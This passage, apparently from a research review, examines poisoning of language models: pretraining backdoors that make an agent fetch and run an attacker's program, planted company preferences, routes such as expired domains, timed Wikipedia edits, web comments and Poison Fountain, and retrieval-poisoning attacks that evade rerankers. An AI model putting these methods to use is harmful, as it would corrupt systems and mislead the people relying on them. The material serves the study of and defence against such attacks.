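In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers tested the model soon after poisoning it. Developers usually keep training the model, which can weaken what an attacker has planted.

Souly and colleagues gave one version of Pythia five batches of planted text near the end of its pretraining, then finished the original schedule, about 1,000 steps, on clean text. The German backdoor faded quickly at first, then more and more slowly, and was still partly working at the end. In three other poisoned versions, the backdoor started close to 100% success but faded at different speeds, for reasons the team could not identify. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set it off straight after poisoning, but this soon stopped, which would have made a tester less likely to stumble on the backdoor.

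When the team placed all the planted examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked faster still. The team fine-tuned poisoned models on questions in German with answers in English. In GPT-3.5, 50 to 100 such examples greatly reduced the backdoor, with its success rate below 30% by 100 examples. In Pythia, 2,000 examples nearly eliminated it. This is encouraging, but the team knew the attack involved German. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted has no reason to choose those examples. Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether backdoors survive realistic post-training.

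### From planted web text to an agent's commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. Planted documents made up 0.1% of that text. This implies about 500,000 planted documents, since the paper gives 50,000 for 0.01%.

The researchers then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that types commands on a user's computer. They fine-tuned it on example conversations and command-line tasks, trained it on pairs of better and worse answers to safety-related questions, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks whose results could be checked. The imagined attacker contributes web text and knows nothing about these later stages.

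The backdoor makes the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so one memorised command is enough for many different attacks.

Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was ordinary text that occurs naturally on one company's machines, so the attacker would not have to place it there.

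| Trigger | Weights | Success in at least one of 32 tries | Lowest and highest of three training runs | Success on a single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0% to 3.6% | 0.1% |
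| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3% to 9.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8% to 20.0% | 1.8% |

The headline figures are well above the single-try rates because they come from trying each prompt 32 times. The largest model still ran the attacker's command on about half of single tries with the ordinary-text trigger. The trigger also worked with examples of ordinary text that were not in the planted documents, so the model had learned a general pattern rather than a list of strings.

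Clean post-training did very little to remove the backdoor, and its first stage, fine-tuning, made it work far more often. Right after pretraining, the backdoor in the 4-billion-weight models succeeded on an average of 30.2% of prompts over 32 tries, with one run at 1.3% and another at 85.0%. After fine-tuning, the average was 92.0%. The researchers' explanation is that the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format in which the agent would later work. The rate was 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have missed most of the problem.

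Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning, because they measure whether a model can still do its job, and these models could. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The finished agents never produced the attacker's command on a test of everyday command-line requests. When the researchers removed the rare string from the prompts used to test it, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

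The wording of the planted documents mattered a great deal. Hu and colleagues wrote them in two ways, with the same poison rate and the same kind of trigger. The largest model's result was 92.7% with the more effective wording and 3.2% with the other. One can therefore tell little from the number of planted documents without knowing what is in them.

These agents were weak by current standards. The best gave exactly the right command for only about 12% of requests in the command-line test. But the experiment follows an attack from planted text to a harmful action through several stages of clean training, which Souly and colleagues had not done.

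### A planted preference that faded

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found nearly the opposite for belief manipulation. Most of their paper is about whether comments on public websites reach training data, but they also trained models on controlled amounts of planted text to test its effects.

The text favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The researchers pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. Using 20 new questions for each of three pairs of companies, they checked whether each model gave a higher probability to an answer that praised the favoured company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models did so slightly more than half the time.

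At a poison rate of 0.1%, the planted text raised that preference by about 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. After clean instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good answers, the smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, or about 40%. The 709-million-weight model kept 0.9 of 20.7, and the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0, or about 14%. The largest model had also trained on about 20 times as much planted text as the smallest, because its dataset was that much bigger.

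A model that keeps a smaller share of its shift after instruction tuning doesn't always end up with a smaller shift. At the lowest poison rate, 0.001%, the shift after pretraining was 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. After instruction tuning, 1.8 points remained in the smallest model and 2.3 in the largest. There were too few test questions to rank such small remainders with any confidence.

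Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of what an attacker had planted, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept a smaller share. Both results can hold because the experiments differ in several ways, the most important probably being how much the clean training overlapped with the planted behaviour. Instruction tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, which is where a general preference for one company shows up. But the clean examples don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so they never correct the behaviour that follows it.

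Two results from preference training fit this explanation. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* describes a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. Clean preference training on HH-RLHF, a public set of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers, deactivated it. Hu and colleagues used safety comparisons from the same collection, but the training had little effect on their command-line backdoor. The comparisons deal directly with refusing harmful requests and have little to do with computer commands. However, the first backdoor was planted during fine-tuning and the second during pretraining, so overlap may not be the only reason for the different results.

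The variety of the planted documents may matter too. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts for each pair of companies, whereas Hu and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of different documents. The two teams also measured success differently. An attack on an agent counts as a success if the agent produces a bad command at least once in 32 tries, while the preference score is an average over all the questions. Overlap with the clean training cannot explain everything, because the rare-string backdoor stayed weak even though the clean training did not overlap with it either. None of these teams has planted a triggered command and a general preference in the same models, which would help to settle the question.

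### What theory predicts about size

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ask how general degradation grows with the poison rate, ε. Their measure is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. In their own pretraining runs, with models from 135 million to 1.3 billion weights, Δ roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a.

The exponent a measures how quickly the damage shrinks as the attacker plants less. The simplest theory gives a = 2. It assumes that clean training leaves the model near the bottom of a smooth valley, where height represents error. A small amount of poison pushes the model sideways by a distance proportional to ε. Near the bottom, height rises with the square of that distance, so half the poison would do a quarter of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues prove that no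 theory that assumes a valley this smooth can produce such exponents in general.

Their explanation starts from rare examples, which carry much of the useful information in the data. A learner that limits the influence of extreme examples keeps out some of the poison but loses some of that information. The best compromise depends on the amount of poison, which produces a fractional exponent.

In the simplified model, which has an exact solution, the exponent a depends on q, which describes how rare the extreme examples are. If there is plenty of clean data for every feature the model has to learn, a = 2 − 2/q. If there are about as many features as examples, a single planted example can dominate a feature, and a = q/(q + 2). With q = 2, the exponents are 1 and 1/2, so cutting the poison to a hundredth would cut the damage to a hundredth in the first case but only to a tenth in the second.

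For language models, the theory gives no single rule for how size affects damage, because the exponent a depends on the model, the amount of data and how far training has gone. In the team's runs, both C and a were higher for larger models at the end of training. If a small model has C = 1 and a = 1, and a large one has C = 10 and a = 1.5 (invented numbers), the large model suffers about three times as much damage at a poison rate of 10%, but a tenth as much at 0.01%. The model that suffers more at a high poison rate can therefore suffer less at the tiny rates that a real attacker could achieve.

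The theory is exact only for the simplified model. Halder and colleagues need further assumptions to connect it to language models, and they leave how these models behave at very low poison rates to later experiments. The theory also doesn't address whether a backdoor works. The backdoored agents built by Hu and colleagues were about as capable as clean ones, and given a single try with the ordinary-text trigger, the largest ran the attacker's command half the time.

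### Are bigger models easier to poison?

Souly and colleagues argue that attacks get easier as models grow. They reason that an attack needs the same number of planted documents at any model size, while larger models train on more text, which gives an attacker more places to plant them.

The claim that a fixed number of planted documents is enough to change a model has good support for simple behaviours. It held for producing gibberish in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and for fine-tuning when the amount of clean data varied a hundredfold. But the number differs greatly between behaviours. It was below 100 for making GPT-3.5 switch to German and at least 750 for the hidden tool call.

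The idea that a fixed number of documents is enough at every model size is also much less secure for behaviour that has to survive post-training. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five smaller experiments, covering all three model sizes, and the finished agents never ran the command. They also tried 50,000 documents with the rare-string trigger, giving each size of model a dataset in proportion to its weights. Over 32 tries, success was 0.6% at 0.6 billion weights, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. If a fixed number were enough at every size, these rates should be similar, and if larger models were easier targets, they should rise with size. The rates fit neither idea, but they don't refute either one, because each comes from a single training run and repeated runs varied widely.

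Even if the number of planted documents needed stayed constant as models grew, that would show only that larger models are no harder to poison. The claim that they are easier to poison also assumes that larger datasets give attackers more places to plant text. This is plausible if a developer enlarges its dataset by collecting more of the open web, but much less so if the extra text comes from licensed books or the developer's own records. It also depends on how much planted text gets through the developer's filters. The main experiment by Hu and colleagues doesn't test this claim, because every model trained on the same amount of text. Its success rates rose with model size, which suggests that larger models learn or keep this backdoor better, and that is a separate reason for concern.

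The argument also assumes that an attack that works after pretraining still works in the finished product. After clean post-training, the backdoor planted by Hu and colleagues was stronger in larger models, while the preference planted by Graf and colleagues had mostly faded. Souly and colleagues did not post-train their 72 models.

Finally, these results still need to be extended to commercial models, which are much larger. Hu and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as severe there, but their largest model had only 4 billion weights. Many developers now also add a late phase of pretraining on high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues say that nobody knows how planted material fares in it. This evidence is a reason not to assume that vast training data makes a large model safe, but it is much weaker support for the claim that large models are easier to poison than small ones.

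## Whether planted web text reaches a training set

In the pretraining experiments, the researchers put the planted documents into the training data themselves. An outsider has to get them there through the web, and other people control most of the steps.

Planted text first has to appear on a public page and still be there when a crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, visits. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archive holds more than 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Common Crawl does not collect pages behind a login, which rules out much of social media. Extraction software then reduces each page to its main text and may remove the planted text along with the menus. Filters drop pages that are repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language. Finally, enough copies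 have to survive extraction and filtering to change the model.

An outside attacker chooses the wording, the sites and the number of attempts. Site owners decide who can post, the crawler's operator decides which pages to copy, and the model's developer decides what to keep. Some developers publish their filters, so the attacker can test a text against them before posting it.

Anyone who owns an established news site can easily get text onto the web. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million state-media articles, all taken from FineWeb, a family of public training datasets built from Common Crawl. Crawlers collect state outlets anyway, so those governments did not have to sneak anything in.

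New sites can also publish in bulk. The Pravda network, which spreads pro-Russian propaganda through more than 190 websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to reach training data rather than human readers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers, though a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a story without having trained on it. TildeOpen's developers excluded the network's domains from their training data. Once someone has identified a propaganda site, developers can easily add it to a blocklist, so a careful attacker would rather write on other people's pages.

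### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated what it would cost to buy expired domains that still appear in a dataset's list of web addresses. Most of the datasets they studied pair images with captions. A domain's new owner can replace the images for everyone who downloads the dataset later, but not the captions, which are stored in the list.

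At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or around 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images, for about $60 a year. Researchers altered only 1,000 images in a private copy of the dataset and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model mislabel the targeted picture 60% of the time.

They also bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, logged every request and answered it with an error message. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already poisoned the data and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who served an advertisement in place of the images.

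Attackers can also plant text through Wikipedia, which forbids crawling of the live site and publishes regular snapshots for developers instead. Volunteers usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but a false edit that is live when the snapshot reaches the article stays in that snapshot for good. The snapshots ran on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time an edit to land just before an article was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could reach 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, and a median of 8.2% in the other languages they studied. They made no edits, and their estimate doesn't account for bans and limits on rapid editing, which would stop anyone long before 6.5%. But an attacker targeting one company needs only a few articles. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) cites the estimate as a reason to test whether planted text still affects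 a model after later training.

Six of the datasets now come with a hash for each image, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes in any way, and the most popular download tool can check it. The check also rejects images that have changed harmlessly. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints, mostly because websites resize and re-encode their pictures. A user who requires a match therefore loses more than half of the images still online. Three datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had no fingerprints, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) still describes buying expired domains as a threat to large datasets.

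Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the timing problem. Carlini and colleagues suggested visiting the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day to include volunteers' corrections. They do not report that Wikipedia adopted either idea.

Buying expired domains is a more limited way to poison language models' training data than the $60 figure suggests. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so a domain's new owner can affect only future crawls. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent public training dataset, though developers often give it extra weight.

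An attacker does not need to time an edit that nobody will reverse. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) examined 125 sourced edits about animal welfare that a group of volunteers had made to 115 Wikipedia articles, many of them about restaurant and supermarket chains. The edits were factual and followed Wikipedia's rules, so they were not poisoning, but an attacker could imitate the method. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on 118 passages from the campaign and 118 random Wikipedia passages. In all five training runs, the ten passages with the most influence on questions about animal welfare came from the campaign. One passage that ranked highly in four of the runs described a restaurant group's promise to phase out eggs from caged hens and a charity's complaint about its slow progress.

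The experiment by Brazilek and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that a small editing campaign measurably shapes how language models handle its subject. Half of their training set came from the campaign, whereas in real pretraining those 125 edits would be a tiny fraction of trillions of tokens. The random passages were also unlikely to help with questions about hens. Finally, the team measured how well the model predicted text, which they acknowledge is different from what a chatbot tells its users.

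### Comments on other people's websites

Most training text comes from millions of ordinary websites rather than from Wikipedia or old lists of addresses, and many of these sites let strangers post on them. Graf and colleagues used a method they named HalfLife to estimate how often a comment planted on such a page would get into a training set. It multiplies three probabilities: that a page from the crawl has comments, that the comment survives text extraction, and that the page survives filtering.

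They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive of December 2025. They then replaced real comments in the stored copies with planted ones, about 38 words long on average, and ran the pages through the public software behind Dolma 3. Here is what would happen to 190,000 attempts on pages picked at random from the crawl:

| Step | Share that gets through | Left of 190,000 |
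|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,645 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 1,338 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 255 |

The last three steps together let through 5.5%, so about 0.13% of attempts survive the whole chain (3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5%). An attacker who wanted 250 surviving documents, which were enough to plant a simple backdoor, would need roughly 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could achieve this.

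Most of those attempts fail because the page has nowhere to comment, which an attacker can see before writing anything. An attacker would need to post about 6,300 comments for 250 to survive. Posting only on English-language pages would reduce that number further.

The 3.4% counts pages where comments appear, but not all of those pages accept comments from strangers, which raises the number of attempts an attacker would need. In a separate count by the same team, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems (23%) took comments without an account. If that share held for the main sample, an attacker without accounts would need more than 800,000 random attempts.

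The target of 250 also comes from work with much longer documents. The documents that Souly and colleagues planted averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 38-word comment is perhaps 50. So 250 surviving comments would contain about 3% as much planted text, and nobody has tested whether that would be enough.

Rewording the comments hardly helps them get through the filters. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise them over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the share that survived did not rise significantly. This is probably because the filters assess whole pages, so a comment on a good page is kept along with the page. Even a comment with the claim that gravity does not exist in Australia passed the quality filter.

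Paid advertisements, which can put text on thousands of sites at once, fail at the extraction step. The team found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the stored pages. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the page's code fetches the advertisement only when someone opens the page in a browser, and Common Crawl does not run that code. When the team reloaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared, but inside sealed frames that hide their content from the surrounding page. None of the text that leaked out came from an advertiser. The study left out sponsored articles, which are part of the page's own text but need the publisher's approval.

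### What happens when a model rewrites the page

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of planted text, using pages that had already passed all the filters. Random gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents. In text meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, the harmful answer survived in 70.0% of cases, but the trigger the attack depends on survived in only 6.7%. Plain claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of cases.

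Rewriting therefore removes the gibberish backdoor, the attack for which 250 documents were enough. It leaves about two-thirds of the planted claims, but that kind of poison mostly faded from the larger models after instruction tuning. A trigger made of ordinary text, like the one that worked best on the agents built by Hu and colleagues, might survive both rewriting and instruction tuning, but the rewriting test did not include one.

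### What simulated comments cannot show

The team didn't post these comments on a live site because that could have harmed the site and its readers. Every method worked on test copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, but those copies had no moderator and their default settings allowed anonymous comments. On a real site, a spam filter might block the comment or the owner might delete it. The crawler also has to return after the comment is posted and before it is deleted, and HalfLife has no term for that. Its first factor treats every page with comments as open to the attacker, so 0.13% is probably too high for a random page on the live web.

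The filtering result comes from one set of filters, and a commercial developer's filters may be stricter or looser. Simply removing comment sections would reduce planted text's chance of reaching the training set to nearly zero.

### Poison Fountain

Some people are already trying to poison training data on the live web. In January 2026 a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to feed bad data to AI companies' crawlers. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that its organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and write that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An unnamed insider told The Register, a technology news site, that the members work for major US AI companies. By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing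 a growing online movement with the same aim. The attack is untailored and meant to harm any model trained on the data.

A website owner can hide links to Poison Fountain's data or set up a server to forward crawlers' requests to the service, which writes new text or code for every request. The output looks ordinary but often contains mistakes. For example, one baseball report covered a nonexistent team, the "Fort Worth Astros".

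Landymore wondered at the launch how many sites would take part and whether AI companies would filter the data out. To investigate, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 responses from the service and checked a sample of 322 by hand. About 68% of the sample contained at least one false fact, piece of broken logic, or misused or invented programming function. They found no defects in the rest of the supposedly poisoned responses they checked.

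They also studied crawler tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages to waste its time. The best known, Nepenthes, strings words together according to how often they follow one another in real text.

The team then searched Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026 for pages from addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. They found 564 distinct documents:

- 495 from the Nepenthes maze
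- 55 from a tarpit that a blogger had built
- 14 from Poison Fountain

At its usual rate, Common Crawl would have collected about 18 to 30 billion pages in those six months. All 564 documents came from sites run by the tools' developers. The one independent Poison Fountain site on the list did not appear in the archive. Two other sites, run by the developer of a tarpit called Iocaine, supplied another 4,353 documents, but nobody had disclosed those sites on Reddit.

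These counts are minimums. Poison Fountain never produces the same text twice, so researchers cannot find its text by searching the archive for a recurring phrase. They must already know the web address. AI companies also run their own crawlers and do not publish what they collect. Even so, the visible result of half a year of campaigning was 14 documents from the organisers' own server.

### Filters check form, not truth

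Planted text that gets into Common Crawl can still be filtered out before it reaches a training set. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the filters behind three public datasets of web text and measured how much of each kind of document got through.

| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
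| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The FineWeb and C4 filters kept Poison Fountain's text more often than ordinary web pages, mainly because under a third of the ordinary pages were in English. Genuine technical documentation is a better comparison, because most of Poison Fountain's text imitates it. FineWeb's filters removed nearly all the genuine documentation, while C4's kept about half of it and about half of Poison Fountain's text. A single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, accounted for 97% of the Poison Fountain text that the filters removed, and none of the text was removed for being wrong.

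Small changes in form can greatly affect whether text passes a filter. When the team rebuilt the blogger's tarpit, one change to the punctuation of its nonsense paragraphs raised its survival rate under FineWeb's filters from 16.4% to 91.9%.

Computer code got through most easily. The filters behind StarCoder2, a code model, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of real code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. About two-thirds of Poison Fountain's code had defects, both before and after filtering. However, StarCoder2 is trained on files from public code collections, not web pages, so somebody would first have to upload the code to one of those collections.

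Filters are no better at catching poison that researchers have shown to work. The team compared how often examples from three published attacks and their clean originals survived filtering, and the rates differed by less than 7 percentage points in every comparison. Filtering is still an obstacle because it discards most text, poisoned or clean, so an attacker has to plant many copies to be sure that some get through.

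Developers can instead restrict the sources they collect from. For the web part of *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a training dataset limited to openly licensed text, people checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept 537. They were checking copyright, but the resulting list also excludes any site that an attacker sets up later. This approach leaves a developer with a much smaller dataset.

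Zhang and colleagues also searched the released version of FineWeb. In two monthly crawls totaling more than 443 million documents, they found one page of Nepenthes nonsense. It included the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with 98.5% confidence. The two crawls had captured 36 pages of the maze before filtering, so one remaining page is about the number expected from the rebuilt filters.

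That page shows that text from such a tool can get from a website into a published training set. FineWeb ends in June 2025, before Poison Fountain began, so it can't show whether Poison Fountain's text has done the same. Nobody has shown that the output of any of these tools has changed a model, and one page among 443 million documents is unlikely to have that effect.

### What an outsider can do to one company

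An attacker can tailor planted web text to one company but cannot deliver it specifically to that company's model, because the text goes either to every developer who uses the crawl or to none. The garage's ally does not know which developer supplies the insurer, when that developer last collected data or which filters it used. The ally also cannot test the result until a new model comes out, and by then the insurer may have changed suppliers.

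The number of planted documents needed is a further obstacle to making an assistant misbehave. In the strongest demonstration of a backdoor in the insurer's position, Hu and colleagues built command-line agents using about 500,000 planted documents. At the HalfLife rates for pages that already have comments, an attacker would have to post more than 12 million comments for that many to survive.

An outsider has a better chance of influencing what models say about a company. A false claim needs no trigger, often survives rewriting and does not depend on which model the company uses, because it is aimed at the public. A lesser-known company may be more exposed, since a model has read little else about it. This is a guess, because Graf and colleagues tested famous names such as Boeing and Pfizer, and even there the effect mostly faded. A false page can mislead people sooner, without any training,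 if an AI search tool finds and quotes it.

If the garage's ally wants to poison the insurer's own model, claim letters are a better route than the web, because the insurer fine-tunes the model on them.

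## Poisoned documents, memories and instructions at run time

Planted claim letters affect the insurer's assistant only after the next round of fine-tuning, which may be months away. A false document in the assistant's search index can affect the next answer, but only if the search retrieves it.

### How a search picks its passages

A retrieval system prepares its documents in advance. It splits each one into passages, often a few hundred words long, and runs every passage through an encoder, a small model that turns text into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers). Texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the system compares it with the passages in the index. A common measure is cosine similarity:

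similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's vector, p is the passage's, and |q| and |p| are their lengths. To get q · p, the system multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. In a simplified example with two entries per vector, if q is (0.8, 0.6) and p is (0.6, 0.8), both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The system gives the model the k passages with the highest scores. Unless its designers have set a minimum score, it returns k passages even when none of them answers the question.

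Suppose that k is 3 and a customer asks the insurer's assistant, "Can Harbour Garage start my repair without an inspection?" The attacker can add one passage to the index and has three drafts to choose from. (The scores are invented.)

| Passage | Written by | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Garages that are not on the approved list need an inspection before work starts | Insurer | 0.84 |
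| The list of approved garages, without Harbour Garage | Insurer | 0.76 |
| The largest claim that the assistant may pay | Insurer | 0.61 |
| Draft A: the customer's question, repeated, with no answer | Attacker | 0.97 |
| Draft B: a notice exempting "our long-standing partner" from the usual checks | Attacker | 0.52 |
| Draft C: the question, then a notice that Harbour Garage has needed no inspection since Monday | Attacker | 0.91 |

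Draft A would rank first but contains nothing that could change the answer. Draft B might be convincing, but it would rank fourth and never reach the model. Draft C would rank first and answer the question. The two genuine passages about inspections would still be in the context, so the model would have to choose between their general rule and Draft C's recent notice about this garage.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these two requirements the retrieval condition and the generation condition. An intruder who can rewrite the system prompt, as CodeWall's agent could have done at McKinsey, can ignore the retrieval condition because no search is involved.

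### Five planted texts among millions

The two conditions can conflict, since the text most similar to a question is the question itself. So Zou and colleagues built each planted text from two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to state the false answer. Their attacker picks a question and a wrong answer to it, and can add five texts to the database for each question. The attacker cannot read the rest of the database or query the model. In the harder version, the attacker also doesn't know which retriever the system uses.

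In the harder version, the attack succeeded on 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, a standard question set, although the database held 2,681,468 clean texts. The paper's headline figure is about 90%. None of the five earlier attacks used for comparison reached 70% on the same questions.

The size of the database offered little protection because a planted text competes only with the few passages closest to the question. If a system retrieves five passages and five planted texts outrank everything else, the model receives no genuine passages.

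But the attacker has to predict what people will ask. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks and 7 defences on five standard question sets and ten expanded versions of them. The attacks worked well on the standard sets but much less well on the expanded ones. More elaborate systems, including conversational ones and agents, were still vulnerable.

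### Rerankers

Many commercial systems now check the search results with a second model, a reranker. The encoder processes the question and each passage separately, which is fast but crude. The reranker processes the question together with each of the top passages and reorders them, so it can detect when an attacker has pasted a question onto a passage where it doesn't belong.

In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested earlier attacks on a system built around Llama 3 8B, using 500 questions from Natural Questions. They tried two rerankers, MiniLM and ELECTRA, both fine-tuned only on clean documents. They also attached the question to every candidate passage, so that a planted text gained nothing by repeating it. One of the attacks, CorruptRAG, plants a single text stating that the true answer is outdated.

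| Planted text | Success without a reranker | With MiniLM | With ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to give the false answer | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded by a language model | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| PoisonedRAG, retriever unknown | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| PoisonedRAG, retriever known | 44.2% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Plain disinformation | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |

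With a reranker, the instruction and the fixed template almost stopped working. Plain disinformation was the weakest attack without a reranker, but adding one weakened it the least, probably because its form is not unusual. Like the filters on training data, a reranker checks whether a passage is relevant and well formed, not whether it is true.

These success rates can also include questions the system got wrong without any attack. It answered only 33.4% of the questions correctly before the attack, and PoisonedRAG succeeded on 72.6%, so more than half of PoisonedRAG's successes must have come on questions the system already got wrong. Those successes still help an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, but the success rate alone makes the system look more reliable before the attack than it was.

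Yang and colleagues then designed an attack to get past the reranker. A language model writes the false passage in a confident, encyclopaedic style, and a program alters about 1% of its characters to raise its score. They report strong results with a single planted document. The full version requires the reranker's weights, which anyone can download if the company uses a public model. An insurer that fine-tunes its own reranker hides the exact weights from the attacker, but Yang and colleagues found that the attack also worked on systems the attacker could not inspect.

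### A single document that poses as an update

Companies use retrieval partly so that new documents can override what the model learned in training. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this. The attacker plants a document that presents the old answer as once accepted, describes invented events that overturned it, and cites several supposed authorities for the new one. In one example, the document uses newly catalogued studio contracts to "correct" the cast list of a 1995 film. The attacker knows the question and can add one document per question, but knows nothing about the victim's model or retriever.

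The attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions in tests using four models of about 4 to 8 billion weights and 100 questions from each of three datasets. It did at least as well as the best earlier single-document attack in every test, and up to 11 percentage points better.

However, the searches were unrealistically easy. For Natural Questions, the index held only 115 to 127 clean passages, compared with 2.7 million in the full collection. One document was planted for each of the 100 questions, so nearly half of the index was poisoned. Success was lowest, at 61% to 63%, on the third dataset, MS MARCO, which had 9,139 clean passages. The datasets also differ in other ways, so index size may not be the whole reason. Still, these results give little reason to expect a 91% success rate against a company with a million documents.

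### Do better models resist?

*InceptionRAG* (2026) describes an attack that spreads a false claim across linked documents, so the model has to connect them to reach the wrong conclusion. The attack succeeded in 88.0% of the Natural Questions trials with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash but in only 46.0% with the much smaller Llama 2 7B. *InceptionRAG* attributes the gap to larger models being better at combining scattered evidence, and so easier to mislead this way. But Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the two models differ in many ways besides size, so this comparison can't show that size caused the gap.

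*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports large differences between newer models. Out of 15 attack scenarios, the attack succeeded in seven against OpenAI's GPT-5.3 (46.7%), nine against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 (60.0%) and 14 against Meta's Llama 4 (93.3%). GPT-5.3 and Claude were only two scenarios apart. The successes also varied in seriousness, because a model may repeat something from a planted document without giving the harmful instructions in it. Claude's answers violated safety rules in one scenario and Llama 4's in 14.

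The search method mattered more than the choice between those two leading models. The attack depended on the search returning its planted documents together. With vector search alone, this happened in 38% of attempts. It never happened with any of the three tested mixtures of vector search and keyword matching. An attacker who expected keyword matching could write the planted documents to suit it, so the rate may not stay at zero.

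The results also depended on the surrounding documents. Among posts from a security question-and-answer site, the planted texts blended in 66.7% of the time, but the search returned them together only 44.4% of the time, and the whole attack succeeded in 11.1% of cases. In FEVER, a collection of factual claims, the search always returned the planted texts together, but they never blended in. An attacker who knows how a company writes its documents therefore has an advantage over one who reuses a stock text.

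### False notes in an assistant's memory

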